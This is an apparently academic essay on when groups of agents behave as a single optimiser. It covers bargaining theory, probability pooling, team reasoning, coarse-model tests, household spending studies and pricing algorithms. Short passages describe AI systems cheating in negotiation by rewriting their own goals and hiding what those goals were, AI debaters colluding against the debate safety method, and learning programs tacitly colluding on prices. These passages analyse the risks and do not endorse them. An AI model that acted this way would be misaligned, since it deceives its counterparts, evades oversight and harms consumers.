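*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a general argument for weighted sums. It considers an agent that acts for two people and can choose at random between policies, meaning complete plans of action. Every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, so if they agreed on a policy that maximised no such sum, another policy would be better for at least one of them and no worse for the other. The right weights pick out one compromise if the possible compromises form a curve. If they form a straight line, as with the cake, the members can toss a coin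 beforehand to decide which agent to become.

A pair that tosses the coin because it values fairness violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a pair that is indifferent between two options stays indifferent when it mixes each with the same third option. A pair that doesn't care whether Ann or Bob gets the cake therefore shouldn't care whether it tosses a coin or gives the cake to Bob. Critics of the axiom reply that rational agents should be able to commit to a value like fairness by prior agreement.

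A defender could try to rescue the axiom by counting "cake won in a fair toss" as a different outcome from "cake by decree". But if neither member cares about this difference, unanimity requires the pair to be indifferent to it too. If the members do care, their utilities were never linear in cake.

### What honesty and trust cost

A merged agent needs to know its members' utilities, and they may gain by lying. If it adds up the payoffs that Ann and Bob report, the opera and the football tie at 3 when both are honest. Ann can then get her way by claiming that the opera is worth 3 to her instead of 2, and Bob can respond by exaggerating how much he likes football. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a member may also seek a larger weight by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal.

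The cake budget has similar weaknesses. Both members gain by claiming to be close to the bakery, and if Ann learns that she will be further away from now on, she has a strong reason to leave. A baker who favours Ann could offer a discount on cakes that only she may eat, which would redirect Bob's money to her.

The members could instead adopt an *incentive-compatible* procedure, in which each does best by being honest. In a random ballot, for example, each writes an option on a slip of paper, and they choose between the two by drawing a slip at random. Ann's slip matters only if they draw it, so she does best to name her true favourite.

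This honesty can make them miss a good compromise. Suppose the opera is worth 2 to Ann and nothing to Bob, the football is worth 2 to Bob and nothing to Ann, and a concert is worth 1.5 to each. If both name their favourites, each expects 1. If both write "concert", each gets 1.5. But if Bob writes "concert", Ann expects 1.75 by writing "opera", and the same temptation applies to Bob, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to compromise.

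In another familiar procedure, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Ann likes both equally, and Bob eats only chocolate. If Ann doesn't know Bob's tastes and puts half of each flavour in each piece, both get a piece worth half the cake to them. Giving Bob all the chocolate and Ann all the vanilla would be just as good for Ann and twice as good for Bob. If Ann does know his tastes, she can offer him a piece with slightly more than half the chocolate and keep nearly three quarters of the cake. Ann and Bob can each make sure of getting at least half by their own standards, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a Pareto optimal split or make the cutter reveal her preferences.

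Members can also divide up responsibilities, vote, or let one of them choose who decides. These arrangements leave each member some control over decisions that nobody foresaw when making the agreement. But members with separate responsibilities can make choices that clash. One member could avoid this by making every decision with both members' interests in mind, but the other would have to trust it to keep doing so.

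Such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own. A proposal called *coalitional agency* tries to give the group both. The members would trade in a prediction market, whose prices would serve as the group's beliefs, and vote on values to set its goals. They would also bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans. The proposal is still a sketch, and nobody has proved that bargaining agents would choose this arrangement.

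Two AI systems may also be able to jointly supervise the building of a successor that has their agreed goals, and then hand over their resources to it. Both must be able to read those goals in the successor's program, which they can't do if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Each agent also has a reason to cheat by changing its own goals before the negotiation. For example, it could modify itself so that it really does become furious without cake, and then truthfully demand more. The other agent could ask for evidence of its earlier goals, such as training records, but an agent clever enough to negotiate may also be able to disguise what its goals were.

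### Betting on a disagreement

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the members to agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell use another cake example to show what changes when members disagree. In their example, with Ann and Bob as the members, a robot will either split a cake between them or give the whole cake to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The cake may be red or green, and neither cares which, but Ann is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

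An even split gives Ann and Bob 20 each. If they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Ann if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% confident of winning the bet.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this plan. If Ann's share of the weight is below 1/3, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives Ann the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but either Ann or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

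Critch derives the rule that a Pareto optimal policy has to follow. After an observation *o*, the agent chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂[*U*₂].

Here *P*₁(*o*) is the probability the first member gave to the observation beforehand, and *E*₁[*U*₁] is that member's expected utility according to its own beliefs. The agent therefore judges each member's interests by that member's own beliefs, and shifts priority towards whichever member predicted the observation better.

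Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Ann the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. A second red cake, with the same disagreement about its colour, would move the weights to about 0.99 and 0.01. The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on evidence, but here it changes each member's influence. If the members have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

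The pair still has a joint objective in the sense that, before anyone sees the cake, its plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. But no fixed weighted sum of their utilities describes what the robot does after the cake is seen. An observer who had seen only red cakes might conclude that the robot serves Ann alone, and would wrongly predict what it does with the first green one. Critch also describes the robot as a single agent with an odd kind of uncertainty, in which either Ann is right about the world and her goals are the correct ones, or Bob is right about both.

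The result assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. This is unrealistic if Bob has seen the recipe, since Ann should then learn from him instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that members could trade such information for weight. Pareto optimality also allows a policy that ignores one member completely, so the members need another standard for choosing their starting weights. A member who keeps losing bets also has less and less reason to stay in the agreement, so Critch and Russell expect more successful negotiations only if the parties remain willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled.

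### Agents as probability distributions

Harsanyi's members always choose the option they like best. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study members that choose at random but favour some outcomes over others. They designed the theory for the parts of a neural network, but it applies to any agents of this kind. Each agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. So an agent that chooses the concert 70% of the time gets more utility from it than from an outcome it chooses 20% of the time.

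There are two standard ways to combine such agents. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of their probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each agent's probabilities to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The logarithmic pool is a probabilistic version of Harsanyi's formula, because the agents' utilities are the logarithms of their probabilities, and multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms.

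Lee and colleagues then ask whether every member can gain, meaning that its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. For example, suppose Ann and Bob have these probabilities and equal weights:

| | Opera | Football | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 29.9% | 0.1% | 70% |
| Bob | 0.1% | 29.9% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.4% | 2.4% | 95.3% |

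Alone, each agent has an average utility of −0.62, using natural logarithms. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.53 for both. A very low probability from either agent works almost like a veto, so the pool nearly eliminates the opera and the football and puts most of its probability on the compromise. The linear pool lowers both averages to −1.47, because it often picks an outcome that one agent would almost never choose alone.

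Lee and colleagues prove that some groups of this kind exist whenever there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes and two members who disagree, one can't gain unless the other loses. Suppose the outcomes are the opera and the football, and Ann gives the opera a higher probability than Bob does. The pooled probability of the opera is lower than Ann's and higher than Bob's, so Ann gains only if she favours the football, and Bob gains only if he favours the opera. They can't both gain, because Bob would then give the opera a higher probability than Ann does, which contradicts the starting assumption.

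Under linear pooling, no member can gain unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues explain this by comparing the linear pool to picking a dictator at random, which is also how the random ballot works. So although the random ballot makes it safe for Ann and Bob to be honest, they can't both gain from it by this standard.

Some pairs of agents can't both gain from pooling, whatever their weights. Suppose Ann gives the opera 80%, and football and a third outcome 10% each. She gains only if the pool gives the opera more than 80%. If Bob has the same preference for football, he gains only if the pool gives football more than 80%. The pool can't do both, because the probabilities would total more than 100%. A coalition can also gain from joining a larger group while one of its own members loses.

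These gains are possible only because the members behave randomly when alone. In the table, Ann likes the concert best but chooses it only 70% of the time, and pooling with Bob makes her more consistent. An agent that always chose its favourite outcome would already have the highest utility available, so it could not gain from a partner. The theorems therefore concern agents that sample from their preferences, as language models do when generating text. They don't show that two ideal maximisers would want to merge.

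### Agreeing on which compromise is fair

Two agents can both want an agreement and still fail because each acts on a different version of it. In a game repeated many times, patient players can sustain almost any division that gives each at least what it could secure alone, as long as both punish departures from it. Many divisions can therefore be equilibria, but both players must follow the same one.

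In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues demonstrate this with learning programs. Their main game is Bach or Stravinsky, a version of Battle of the Sexes with unequal payoffs. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

A *welfare function* scores the pair's payoffs by some standard of what is good for both. One such function is the total, which is highest if they always choose Bach. Another is the payoff of the worse-off player, which is highest if they always choose Stravinsky. A third is the product of their payoffs, which the mathematician John Nash proposed as a bargaining standard. It is highest if they alternate and average 3 and 1.5. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal, and each follows from a reasonable principle.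 The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is easier because mutual cooperation maximises all three functions.

LOLA, one of the learning methods in the experiments, accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other player learns. In 40 training runs on Bach or Stravinsky, pairs that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34. Different runs had settled on different compromises, and players paired across runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players paired across runs still cooperated.

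The other method follows a plan that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from the plan. Two players trained separately to maximise their total payoff averaged 3.87 and 0.97, and two trained to avoid inequality got 2 each. When one player maximised the total and the other avoided inequality, both got 0 because they had learned to cooperate under different welfare functions.

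In a later paper, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. Players with different welfare functions did much worse together than players who shared one. Some players mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to let a player accept several welfare functions and switch when its partner seems to be following another one on the list. Coordination then fails only if the two players' lists have nothing in common. But this flexibility has a drawback, as this table from the earlier draft shows. In the table, the players first announce which welfare functions they accept, then pick at random from those they have in common.

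| | Second accepts total | Second accepts equality | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First accepts equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **First accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If the second player accepts both standards, the first can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the total. If the first accepts both, the second can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If each insists on its own standard, both get nothing. This problem comes from the conflict between the players' goals, because players who have identical payoffs and lack only a convention lose nothing by accepting every option.

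Designers could avoid it by agreeing on a welfare function and a way of playing before releasing their agents. At the extreme, they would coordinate so fully that they might as well build a single agent. A smaller agreement could cover only the most dangerous situations.

Such an agreement may also have to cover the agents' starting beliefs, or priors. Suppose one agent threatens to make another lose 10 unless it gives up 3. The target should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be real. The threatener assumes that both of them put this chance at 50%, so it expects the target to give in and commits itself to the threat. But the target puts the chance at 20% and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. If both had put it at 50%, the target would have given in, and if both had put it at 20%, the threatener would not have committed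 itself. Ann and Bob could profit from their disagreement about the cake because each knew what the other believed, but here the disagreement was hidden and left both agents worse off.

### Asking what "we" should do

Two agents may also act as one without merging or signing a contract, if each thinks about the problem from the pair's point of view. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed this idea, called *team reasoning*. Their standard example is the Hi-Lo game, in which two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

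Best responses alone don't justify choosing High, though almost everyone thinks it is the obvious choice. High is better only if the other player chooses it with probability above 1/3. The same is true for the other player, so each can justify Low by expecting the other to choose it, and both choosing Low is a Nash equilibrium. Making the players care about each other doesn't help, because their payoffs are already identical.

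A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Of the four combinations, both choosing High is best for the pair, so each player works out their own part in it and chooses High, without first having to predict the other's choice. The payoffs stay the same, but the unit that chooses is now the pair instead of each individual.

Critics reply that ordinary reasoning can also lead to High. A player who expects the other to choose at random should choose High, because 1/2 is above 1/3, and so should a player who expects the other to reason this way. This explanation doesn't require a "we", but it assumes each player believes that the other thinks less deeply.

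The two explanations predict different choices in the lever game, where each of nine levers pays 1 and a tenth pays 0.9 if both players choose it. With a partner who picks any of the ten at random, the expected payoff is 0.1 for each of the nine levers and 0.09 for the tenth. Players who expect a random partner therefore choose among the nine, and so do players who expect their partner to reason this way. Team reasoners look for the best plan that both players can follow, and choose the tenth.

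A harder question for the theory is when people should reason as a team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoners who want the highest total both cooperate, but either could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting alone. A critic could object that asking what "we" should do avoids the question of what "I" should do. Bacharach treated identification with a group as a psychological matter that depends on how people see their situation. Sugden put more emphasis on assurance, meaning that each member has reason to believe the others are also reasoning as a team.

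Even with that assurance, partly shared goals don't settle what is best for "us". Two team reasoners in Bach or Stravinsky can each sincerely put the pair first, one by maximising the total payoff and the other by maximising the lower of the two payoffs. The first then goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, so both get nothing.

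## How can one test whether a pair is a single agent?

An observer usually can't see whether two agents have merged, signed a contract or reasoned as a team, so they have to judge from the pair's behaviour. One rough method, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is to treat the pair as a rational agent and check whether the resulting predictions come true. Turning this into a test requires a definition of success and a list of the situations in which the predictions must hold.

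### A test that any definite choice passes

The example of two coin-tossers who each have intent individually but not as a pair comes from Vanessa Kosoy's reply to Jan Kulveit's post. Her model, which covers any number of agents, has a set of possible decisions, a set of possible worlds, and a known process that turns a decision and a world into an outcome, perhaps with some randomness. To test a group, one treats its members' choices as a single decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world.

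This last step is why the tossers get different verdicts when tested alone and together. An observer who tests one agent alone treats the other as part of the world, and that other agent might be predicting any fixed choice. When both are tested together, there is no predictor outside the pair. Each agent can choose heads, tails or a toss, so the pair has nine joint decisions. Only the four without a toss can be the pair's single best decision, so only those show collective intent.

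But all four pass regardless of what the agents want. Requiring a single best decision excludes constant functions, but an observer can still pick a function afterwards to fit. Kosoy herself calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

### Two routes to the same prediction

Jørgensen and colleagues make the test harder by changing the pair's situation. They start with a detailed model that includes what each member does and the rule it follows. They then write a coarse model in which a single agent replaces the members. A map translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the coarse one, and each permitted change to the detailed model into a change to the coarse one.

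There are now two ways to predict the effect of a change. One can make the change in the detailed model, work out how the members respond, and then simplify the result. Or one can simplify first, make the translated change in the coarse model, and work out what the single agent does. The coarse model is valid if both routes give the same prediction for every permitted change, and also when nothing changes. With τ for the map on outcomes and ω for the map on changes, the condition for each change *y* is

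τ(detailed outcome after *y*) = coarse outcome after ω(*y*).

Where outcomes are random, their probabilities must match.

Suppose the coarse model replaces Ann and Bob with a maximiser of their total payoff, and consider only non-random choices. The two routes give the same result until the stadium offers free dinners. The maximiser then switches to the football, but meeting at the opera is still an equilibrium for Ann and Bob, so the coarse model fails.

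A pair with identical goals can also fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the payoffs of the Hi-Lo game. If each player plays a best response to the other, both may settle on Low, but a single agent would only choose High. If each player instead chooses as if it moved first and the other would adapt, both choose High and the coarse model is valid. The players and payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether the pair counts as a single agent depends on the kind of rationality the observer assumes. The second result also requires a single best outcome. If matching on High and matching on Low both had a payoff of 2, each player could expect the other to follow it to either, and they might choose differently.

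The result of the test also depends on which changes are permitted. The coarse model of the Hi-Lo pair has one decision, which represents both players' choices. An observer can change the payoffs or set both choices at once, but can't fix one player's choice and watch the other, because the coarse model has no equivalent of that change. Passing the test therefore supports the counterfactual claim only for the permitted changes. If no changes are permitted, the coarse model only has to match what the pair already does.

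The method compares equilibria, whatever process led to them. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it doesn't capture learning itself, or the cycles that learning programs sometimes fall into.

### Members that never adapt

Any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, so Jørgensen and colleagues add a requirement for non-trivial agents. A non-trivial agent must respond rationally to its utility in every context, and its rule must differ between at least two contexts.

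The requirement is that the rule must change, not just the action. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 18 °C acts differently on cold and warm days but always follows the same rule. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, while a person who wanted to be warm would stop turning it on. By this definition, only the person can be a non-trivial agent.

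The requirement alone doesn't exclude constant utilities, so something whose rule changes haphazardly would still qualify. The observer therefore has to state a utility that rules out some behaviour.

Proposition 16 in the paper gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. Each member must follow a rule that stays the same in all contexts, as two thermostats would. The coarse model must also keep apart all the different things the group can observe, and every possible change in it must correspond to some change in the detailed model. Any two contexts in the coarse model can then be produced by changes in the detailed one. Because the members' rules are the same in both contexts, the group responds to what it observes in the same way in both. The single agent that stands for the group therefore does too, which makes it trivial.

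The condition about observations is necessary because leaving out detail can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. Suppose the coarse model records only whether it is day or night. Days are colder in winter, so the thermostats turn the heating on during more of them. Their response to "day" then seems to change with the season, although neither thermostat has changed its rule about temperature.

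Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help to check AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other. The method could fail if the debaters colluded to pursue some other goal. Proposition 16 offers little reassurance yet, because training would normally adapt the debaters' rules to their situation. Its converse doesn't hold either, since members that do adapt may still fail to form a single agent.

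### Neither part wants the reward

The clearest pair to pass the test is the actor and critic in a machine learning system called actor-critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is to predict the reward accurately, while the actor's is to get a high prediction from the critic. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, since the critic is just as successful when it correctly predicts a low reward, and the actor would meet its goal even if a high prediction were false.

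Suppose the actor can choose action A, which leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, or action B, which leads there with probability 0.9. Otherwise the system ends up in state 0. The chance of a reward is 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0. An accurate critic scores A at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 and B at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the actor chooses B. Swapping the two states' chances of reward changes the scores to 0.62 and 0.26, so the actor chooses A. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all values of these probabilities, so a single reward-maximising agent is a valid coarse model of the pair.

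Examining the actor and critic separately can hide the pair's incentive to influence the state. A standard graphical method for finding incentives, designed for single agents, suggests that neither component has such an incentive. The coarse model, which treats the pair as one agent, shows the incentive, because an agent that wants reward has a reason to bring about whichever state yields more of it.

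This result also depends on which changes are permitted. These include changes to the actions, states and rewards, but not to the critic, which has no counterpart in the coarse model. If someone reversed the critic's scores, the actor would choose the worse action every time, and the coarse model could not predict this.

The proof also assumes that the critic scores both actions correctly, including the one the actor doesn't take. The critic's own goal doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that after the swap the critic scores B correctly at 0.26 but wrongly scores A at 0.1. The actor chooses B, so the critic is never penalised for its error about A, and neither component has a reason to change. The pair then keeps getting a reward of 0.26 when 0.62 was available. A real system has to explore to avoid this.

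### Measuring how nearly a group passes

Most groups won't match a coarse model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely one fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizen *i* of a country that pollutes at level *q*, when the world total is *Q*, has utility

*aᵢq* − *bᵢq*² − *dᵢQ*².

Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffer from worldwide pollution. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers lowered the citizens' taste for pollution, *aᵢ*, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

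The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in the citizens' tastes into changes in the countries' tastes, then tested its predictions on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change. Errors are summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | How it sets the level | Coarse model's error | Baseline error | Change in error |
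|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) | Maximises the citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest reporting best | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | Takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | Lets one randomly drawn citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

A country with VCG voting is exactly a single agent here, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives another function of the same form. If a tax lowers one citizen's *a* by 0.1, the country's *a* falls by 0.1, whether one makes the change before or after adding up the utilities. The remaining 5% of the error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

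No such formula guarantees the result for median voting, so its low error is more informative. However, the researchers tested only changes drawn at random from one distribution for all the citizens of a country. A campaign aimed only at the keenest polluters would be a harder case, because it would lower the VCG level but leave the median unchanged unless it moved some of them past the median.

Under the random dictator rule, the country behaves exactly like one agent, the dictator, in any one draw, but the next draw may put someone else in charge. The baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that most of the error comes from not knowing who will be drawn. The rule's poor score shows that no stable agent predicts each decision, but it is weaker evidence about whether such an agent could predict the country's average behaviour.

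### Does a couple shop like one person?

Economists have tested real pairs in this way for decades, because they often model a household as a single consumer with one utility function and one budget. The simplest prediction of this *unitary* model is *income pooling*, meaning that the household's purchases depend on its total income and not on who receives it.

A second prediction concerns prices. Let *qᵢ* be the quantity of good *i* that a household buys, *pⱼ* the price of good *j*, and *x* the total budget. The Slutsky matrix, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, has the entries

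*Sᵢⱼ* = ∂*qᵢ*/∂*pⱼ* + *qⱼ* ∂*qᵢ*/∂*x*.

The entry *Sᵢⱼ* is the effect of a rise in the price of *j* on purchases of *i*, when the household also gets just enough money to afford what it bought before. For a single consumer, *Sᵢⱼ* = *Sⱼᵢ*, for the same reason that *b* had to equal *c* for two agents who each controlled one variable. A single consumer's compensated purchases are the slopes of one function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of satisfaction, so the effects must match in pairs.

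For example, suppose Ann and Bob each control half of a weekly budget of £100. Ann spends a fifth of her money on tea, Bob spends a fifth of his on coffee, and the rest goes on food. Tea and coffee both cost £1 a packet, so they buy ten packets of each. If the price of coffee rises by 10p and the couple gets £1 in compensation, Ann receives 50p and spends a fifth of it on tea, buying 0.1 packets more. If the price of tea rises by 10p instead, Bob buys 0.1 packets more coffee. The two effects are equal, so the couple passes as one consumer.

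But suppose Ann works in the coffee trade, and a rise in the price of coffee gives her more say at home, raising her share of the budget to 50.5%. She now controls about £51 and buys 0.2 packets more tea. A rise in the price of tea still leads to only 0.1 packets more coffee. No single consumer's responses would differ in this way, but the couple's purchases are still Pareto optimal.

The *collective* model allows for such couples. It assumes only that the partners' decisions are Pareto optimal, however they reach them. In the standard version, the couple maximises a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the weights may shift with prices and incomes. For a couple, the Slutsky matrix then has the form

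*Sᵢⱼ* = *σᵢⱼ* + *uᵢvⱼ*,

where *σᵢⱼ* = *σⱼᵢ*. The first term is the response of a couple whose weights are fixed. In the second, *vⱼ* measures how much a compensated rise in the price of *j* increases Ann's weight, and *uᵢ* how much more of *i* the couple buys when her weight goes up. All the asymmetry must come from this one product, because power can only shift along one line, from Bob to Ann or back. The condition has no force with fewer than five goods, since any asymmetry then fits.

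Browning and Chiappori (1998) derived this condition in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* and tested it on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for two-person households, but not for people living alone. For the couples, they also rejected income pooling, but none of the collective model's restrictions.

The comparison with single people is the strongest part of this evidence, because poor data or a wrong theory of demand should have made symmetry fail for them as well. The support for the collective model is weaker, since a real violation can go undetected in noisy data. If the model is right, a couple maximises some joint objective at any given prices and incomes, but that objective changes when prices or incomes do. The outcome claim then holds in each situation, with weights specific to that situation, but the counterfactual claim fails for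 any fixed set of weights.

### When the money moves to the other partner

Income pooling is hard to test because who earns what in a couple is rarely random. A woman who takes a better-paid job may also need new clothes for it, so her income and her spending on clothes can rise together even if the couple pools everything. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, studied a change that couples hadn't chosen, the British government's transfer of a substantial child allowance to wives in the late 1970s. Under income pooling, this shouldn't have affected what couples bought, but spending shifted from men's clothing towards women's and children's clothing at the time of the reform.

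Other things may also have changed in those years. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, a reply with the same main title, repeated the analysis and found that spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's among couples without children, whom the reform did not affect. Fisher (2014), reviewing the earlier work in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, notes that the change among parents was not statistically significant when compared with these couples.

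Fisher also describes a 2008 study by Ward-Batts, who extended the analysis to more goods. After the reform, families spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and restaurant or takeaway meals, and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. Childless couples did not show similar shifts. The clothing result alone is doubtful evidence against pooling, but the wider pattern is harder to attribute to a general change in fashion.

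A later reform allowed for a comparison group from the start. Before 2003, a British benefit for low-paid working families usually arrived with the main earner's wages. The benefit averaged about £81 a week, and the main earner in couples who received it earned about £201 a week before tax. In April 2003, the government split the benefit in two and paid the part for children to whichever partner was their main carer. The amounts and conditions hardly changed. Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the reform affected less.

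He found no effect on broad categories of spending, but he did find effects on narrower categories within them. Families spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. Some of the strongest effects were on things the whole family uses: families spent more on the home and less on holidays. These results count against pooling, though Fisher calls the effects modest. Testing many narrow categories also raises the risk of finding some effects by chance, and the results rely on the assumption that both groups' spending would otherwise have changed in the same way.

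Fisher argues that the results fit partners who care about different shared goods and who each decide separately what to contribute to the household. Unlike partners in the collective model, they need not reach a Pareto optimal outcome. Rejecting the unitary model therefore does not show whether a couple cooperates well.

A pair can also pass the income-pooling test without acting as a single agent. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an income of 6, and each decides alone how much to put towards a shared garden. Each one's utility is the money they keep multiplied by the total spent on the garden. In equilibrium each contributes 2 and keeps 4, so each has a utility of 4 × 4 = 16. If each contributed 3, both would get 3 × 6 = 18. If 1 of Bob's income goes to Ann instead, she contributes 3 and he contributes 1, so both still keep 4 and the garden still gets 4. The couple passes the test because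 the transfer doesn't change how much either keeps or what the garden gets, although each partner acts alone and both are worse off than they could be.

The couple behaves exactly like one consumer who maximises the product of Ann's money, Bob's money and the garden. When either partner changes their contribution, this product moves in the same direction as that partner's utility, so it is an ordinal potential. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both partners increase the same function but reach an outcome that neither would choose for the pair. The couple resembles one consumer only while both contribute. If Ann has 9 and Bob has 3, Bob stops contributing, Ann contributes 4.5, and the couple's spending changes although its total income has not. An observer who moved only small sums between them would not discover this.

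## Do separately built AI agents act as one optimiser in practice?

Two competing sellers are easier to test than a couple, because economists can calculate in advance what a single owner of both businesses would charge. The sellers' goals overlap only in part, because both earn more when prices are high but each wants to be the cheaper of the two. Many firms already let software set their prices, and some have started to use language models for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect AI agents from different organisations to interact increasingly often, and warn that these interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

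### The distance between two sellers and one owner

The *profit-gain index* compares what sellers earn with two benchmarks. Competitive profit is what they would earn at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. The index is

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the sellers earn 18, and would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, the index is (18 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.8. An index of 1 means that the outcome claim is true of their total profit. The index can also be negative, either because prices are very low or because they are so far above the monopoly level that they drive customers away.

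Most of the experiments below use a simulated market that Calvano and co-authors introduced in 2020. Each product costs 1 to make, and customers choose between the products or buy nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge 1.92. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) scales profits so that each seller earns 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the single owner's price. But if both charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, that seller's profit rises to about 41 and the other's falls to about 20.

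The sellers face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma in a single round, but if the market lasts, the other seller can retaliate. A seller that undercuts gains about 7 once, then loses about 11 in every later round at the competitive price, so a patient seller that expects retaliation should keep its price where it is. Two sellers can therefore earn the same total profit as a single owner would, although each cares only about its own.

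### Programs that learn their prices together

Calvano and co-authors let copies of a Q-learning program compete in this market. Each program received the previous round's prices and estimated, for every combination of those prices, how much each price it could set would earn in the long run. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this procedure in which training ends once the preferred price for every combination has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Calvano's programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they ended up charging more than the competitive price. They also learned something that looks like retaliation. According to Fish and colleagues, a price cut set off punishments that weakened over several rounds.

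*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a dispute among researchers about whether such programs have really learned a strategy. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and co-authors, showed that outcomes that look collusive can come from too little exploration. For example, suppose a simpler program keeps one estimate of its earnings for each price. It tries 1.66 when its rival happens to be testing 1.50, and earns about 21, compared with the 34 it gets when both charge 1.92. It therefore rates 1.66 as the worse price and, as its experiments die out, never tries it again. Both programs may then stay at 1.92 even if neither would respond to a price cut by the other. This is the same action shadowing that misleads cooperative learners, but here it increases the pair's profits.

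The punishments count against the simplest form of this explanation, because a program that is merely stuck at a high price would not be expected to react when its rival cuts its price. But they don't show that profit-seeking programs in general learn to act as one. Asker and co-authors found that the program's design matters, in particular whether it also learns from the profits it *would* have made at other prices. A program that did so would soon learn that it could make a profit of 41 at a price of 1.66.

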